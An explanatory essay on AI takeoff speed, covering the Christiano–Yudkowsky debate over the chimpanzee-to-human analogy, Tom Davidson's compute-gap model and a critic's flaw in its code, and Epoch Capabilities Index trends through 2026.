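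Ngo concludes that Christiano's reply is "a plausible consideration, but far from fully convincing", and says he has moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. One reader thought he should have moved further, because Christiano seems to need a yes to both of Ngo's questions, and the chance of that is only 15% (0.5 × 0.3) if the answers are independent. Ngo answered that he was criticising a rebuttal of one piece of evidence for a larger claim, and that at each step he was less confident that he had identified the right issue. His caution seems right, because his readers disagreed about which answer helped which side. Some took the existence of simple changes to chimpanzees as a sign that AI will make similar leaps.

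### Shah's defence

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano in the discussion of Ngo's post. He objected to the idea that evolution had overlooked culture, comparing evolution to a student who spends years on physics, then quickly learns abstract algebra when she needs it for a problem in general relativity. A graph of her skill at algebra would show a sudden leap, although her physics improved steadily. Shah thought it would be odd to say that she had overlooked algebra until then, because she was trying to learn physics.

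Shah doubts that a monkey with slightly more culture than its neighbours would have more children, which is all that evolution selects for. He would expect monkeys bred for their progress towards a technological civilisation to get there more smoothly than our ancestors did. AI developers resemble such a breeder. Shah thinks that even if they were as clumsy as evolution, they would make continuous progress as long as they kept judging their systems by usefulness. Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking that the monkeys' progress would be about as abrupt as ours was.

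Selecting directly for a trait doesn't guarantee smooth progress in it, as Tom Davidson shows with an imaginary case in which evolution selects animals only for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, each a little faster than the last, and then, by accident, humans, who run slowly but can build rockets. The top speed then jumps, even though evolution was selecting for speed throughout. Davidson thinks the case slightly raises the chance of a sudden jump in AI. He gives it little weight because it is a single, imaginary example and because AI research differs from evolution in other ways.

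### Yudkowsky's answer

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky calls the central argument of "Takeoff speeds" an argument from ignorance. Christiano says that AI developers will be doing something different from what evolution did, so the result may differ. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't show the result will be smooth. Evolution turned an ape into a human by adding a fairly small number of genes, and the new brain could handle chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which it had evolved for. Small changes can therefore have very wide effects, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time.

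He also argues that a system can have most of the right parts without having much of the effect. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of our "brain tech" but have had much less than 10% of our effect on the world. He makes the same point by asking which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached 10% of Amazon's value, and which digital currency did a tenth of Bitcoin's business a year before Bitcoin.

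Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases others, and the reaction grows or dies out depending on how many of these split another atom. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, a thousand neutrons will have died out after 10,000 rounds. If it leads to 1.001, there will be about 22 million. A small adjustment turns one reactor into the other. He thinks that AI able to improve itself will have a similar threshold.

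These cases show that leaps happen, but not how often, because he chose them for being leaps. Ngo mentions research by AI Impacts that found such leaps to be rare in other technologies. Physicists had also calculated the reactor's threshold in advance, whereas nobody has shown that AI research has a threshold or where it would be.

Yudkowsky accepts part of Christiano's point. He agrees that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for general ability, since neither humans nor chimpanzees evolved to be useful. He also thought in 2021 that the leading AI systems had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", covering many subjects by learning surface patterns from huge amounts of data while remaining less intelligent than a chimpanzee. If AI can spread across the economy in this shallow form, it will have large effects before any leap, as Christiano expects. So far, language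 models fit this account better than they fit a sudden arrival of deep understanding.

### Turning the comparison into a number

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson replaced the question of whether AI will leap with one about quantity. He asked how much more effective compute developers would need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can do 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. His formula splits training computation into computation per dollar and dollars spent:

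effective compute = efficiency of the algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If all three double, effective compute rises eightfold. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he finds anything from 1 to 8 orders of magnitude plausible. A small gap would mean AI passes quickly from useful to all-purpose, as in the argument from evolution.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude |
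|---|---|
| The most that full automation could need, less what was clearly too little for 20% | Under about 9 |
| How much language models improve with more training | About 5 |
| How ability varies with brain size in humans and animals | About 2 |
| Some tasks may need training in which each attempt lasts months | Over 5 |
| Fitting AI into part of a job may be nearly as hard as automating all of it | Smaller than otherwise |

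The biological estimate starts from data suggesting that people with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher. A brain ten times as large is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 120 points. Davidson thinks that would be enough to get from doing 20% of tasks to doing all of them, though he calls this "extrapolating heroically". The gap is 2 orders of magnitude if an AI model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much training, or 1 if the amount of training grows only in proportion to size.

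The figure of 5 points is reasonable. A man whose brain is 10% larger than average is about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and with a correlation of 0.276 between volume and intelligence, his expected IQ is about 5 points above average. The extrapolation to chimpanzees is much weaker. By the same rule, a brain a third the size of ours should lower IQ by about 58 points, which would give a chimpanzee an IQ of 42. Most people with that score can talk, but no chimpanzee can. So either brain size explains only part of the gap between the species, or the rule fails over such a large difference in size.

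Davidson gives the biological evidence little weight on its own. He points out that AI may be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so a quite limited system could do 20% of the work. That would make the gap larger than the differences between people suggest. He uses the comparison with brains mainly as a reason not to put the gap much above 5.

Davidson converted the gap into years by estimating how fast effective compute would grow. From human investment alone, he expected it to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and then by 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer take a growing share of the world's chips. At an average of 0.5, crossing 4 orders takes 8 years. AI that helps with research shortens the crossing. If it does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. If there is plenty of AI labour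 for its half, output could rise as much as eightfold. Including this help, Davidson's best guesses give about 5 years. Simulations in which all the uncertain numbers varied together gave the three-year forecast mentioned earlier.

| Chance that the step from 20% to 100% is shorter | Simulations | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
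| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson widened the range himself because the simulations leave out some kinds of sudden progress, as well as delays in training and using new systems. His model assumes that AI improves through better and larger versions of existing methods, so the simulations give little reason to reconsider to someone who, like Yudkowsky, expects a new method to change everything.

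### A flaw in the model

A critic who read the code of Davidson's model found that raising the training requirement for the hardest tasks has the strange effect of lowering it for the easiest ones. Davidson's best guesses are that, with 2020 algorithms, AI needs 10³² operations of training to do 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ to do all of them. The code calculates the requirements for easier tasks from the gap between these two numbers. If the second number is raised to 10³⁹ and the first is left alone, the requirement for the easiest 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about twelve, from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹.

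This brings forward the date when AI can do 6% of tasks, by about two and a half years in the critic's example. The model assumes that investors will take notice at that point. The shift makes little sense, since evidence that surgery is harder to automate is no reason to expect AI to master spell-checking sooner. The critic rewrote the formula to keep the early requirements fixed, then tested a case in which one clever trick takes AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. Takeoff lasted about nine months with the old formula and about a month longer with the new one, so the flaw hardly affected its length in that case.

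The critic's broader objection, which is harder to address, is that the model varies its inputs largely independently, when in reality they may be connected. For example, if poor data delays the automation of later tasks, investors may lose interest. A slow takeoff would then come with later AGI, even if training AGI needs no more computation than before. Davidson's result that a slower takeoff means earlier AGI, for a given difficulty of building AGI, holds in the model but may not apply in reality.

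### From brain size to months

The same method gives a rough figure for the gap between chimpanzees and humans. The human brain is about three times as large as the chimpanzee brain, and a model three times as large needs three times as much computation for each piece of training data. Developers also usually train larger models on more data. If the data also triples, training takes nine times as much computation, or about one order of magnitude more.

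Suppose that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, with computation multiplying by five and better algorithms by three. These rates are assumptions, and they are faster than Davidson's. The time to cross a gap is then

years = log(size of gap) / log(yearly growth)

so a gap of nine times takes log 9 / log 15 = 0.81 years, or about 10 months.

| Gap | At Davidson's average of 0.5 orders a year | At fifteenfold growth a year |
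|---|---|---|
| Three times (training in proportion to brain size) | 11 months | 5 months |
| Nine times (training with the square of brain size) | 1.9 years | 10 months |
| 10,000 times (Davidson's best guess) | 8 years | 3.4 years |

If the calculation were reliable, AI could go from a chimpanzee's level to a human's in less than a year. But neurons may not convert to computation in this way. A brain's computation also depends on the connections between its neurons and how often they fire. The location of the neurons matters too, since elephants have more neurons than humans but are not more intelligent. The square rule also assumes that a larger brain gets proportionally more experience. Humans grow up more slowly than chimpanzees, but by one estimate that only doubles the learning period.

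A chimpanzee also learns mostly from its own experience, whereas a human child spends much of that time hearing or reading what other people have already worked out. Evolution has shaped both brains before any of this learning begins, while a model's training has to supply what a brain gets from both evolution and childhood. Tripling the size of an evolved brain may therefore be quite unlike making a model's training nine times as large.

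The best reason for doubt is that developers have already taken steps of this size. Davidson reports that OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2. By the square rule, that increase spans more than two and a half times as many orders of magnitude as the step from chimpanzee to human.

### Whether any model made the leap

GPT-3 came closer than any other early model to a leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Yudkowsky said that "a whole bunch of stuff just seemed to simultaneously click" for it. It could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples, which GPT-2 did badly. But it still lost track of long arguments and had little effect on the economy, so it fell far short of that leap. After GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky said in an interview that it was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had imagined.

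A forum reader placed GPT-2 and GPT-4 on Yudkowsky's old scale of intelligence. If GPT-2 was about as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and GPT-4, four years later, was already past the village idiot, then a model as intelligent as Einstein should have followed within about a year, but none did. Several people replied that language models don't belong at any point on the scale, since GPT-4 wrote better than most people but could not have cleaned a kitchen.

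Another answer, drawn from chess, is that a program much worse than people overall depends on the few things it does well, while one that has caught up is limited by what it does worst. Chimpanzees and humans probably share most of their weaknesses because they share a brain design, so removing one weakness could improve all the abilities it held back at once. A machine has different weaknesses and may have to overcome them one at a time. This would make a sudden leap more likely for an AI built like a brain than for a language model.

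### Steady or sudden progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test can't follow progress for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests. Epoch AI uses at least four scores for each model, from more than three dozen tests in all. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Some of the models that held the highest score when they came out were:

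| Model | Release | Index | Points gained since the row above | Months since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 3.8 | 15 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 7.3 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 5.1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 6.6 | 4 |
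| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 2 |

The closest thing to a leap came in late 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fits one straight line to the best earlier models and another to the best reasoning models. The first rises 6 points a year and the second rises 14. When the second line begins, it is almost 5 points above the first, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate.

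This change partly supports both sides. A new method improved results on many tests within months, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the jump was modest and steady progress followed it, as Christiano would expect. It is also unclear whether the jump came from one small change, since Epoch AI notes that developers began to use more computation for each answer and more trial-and-error training at about the same time. Curves that speed up gradually also fit the data well, so there may have been no distinct jump. A separate index, based on programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

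The data go up to 1 September 2026, just before GPT-6 Astra came out. The best score was then still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, slightly below the trend line's 165 but within its margin of error. The trend predicted that a new leading model in early September would score between about 162 and 171. A score well above that range would have suggested another jump.

An index that averages many tests can hide a sudden improvement in one of them if the other scores don't rise with it. In the roughly nine months when AI went from failing almost all the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles to solving most of them, the best score on the index rose from 147 to 156, slightly less than the trend.

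The index might also miss a change like the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. Toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well on tests about the physical world, so an index made up of such tests would have given them equal scores. The toddlers' advantage was in learning from others, and its largest effects took many generations to appear. If the equivalent for AI is learning on the job, or doing AI research without help, it could change test scores only slightly at first but make them rise much faster afterwards.
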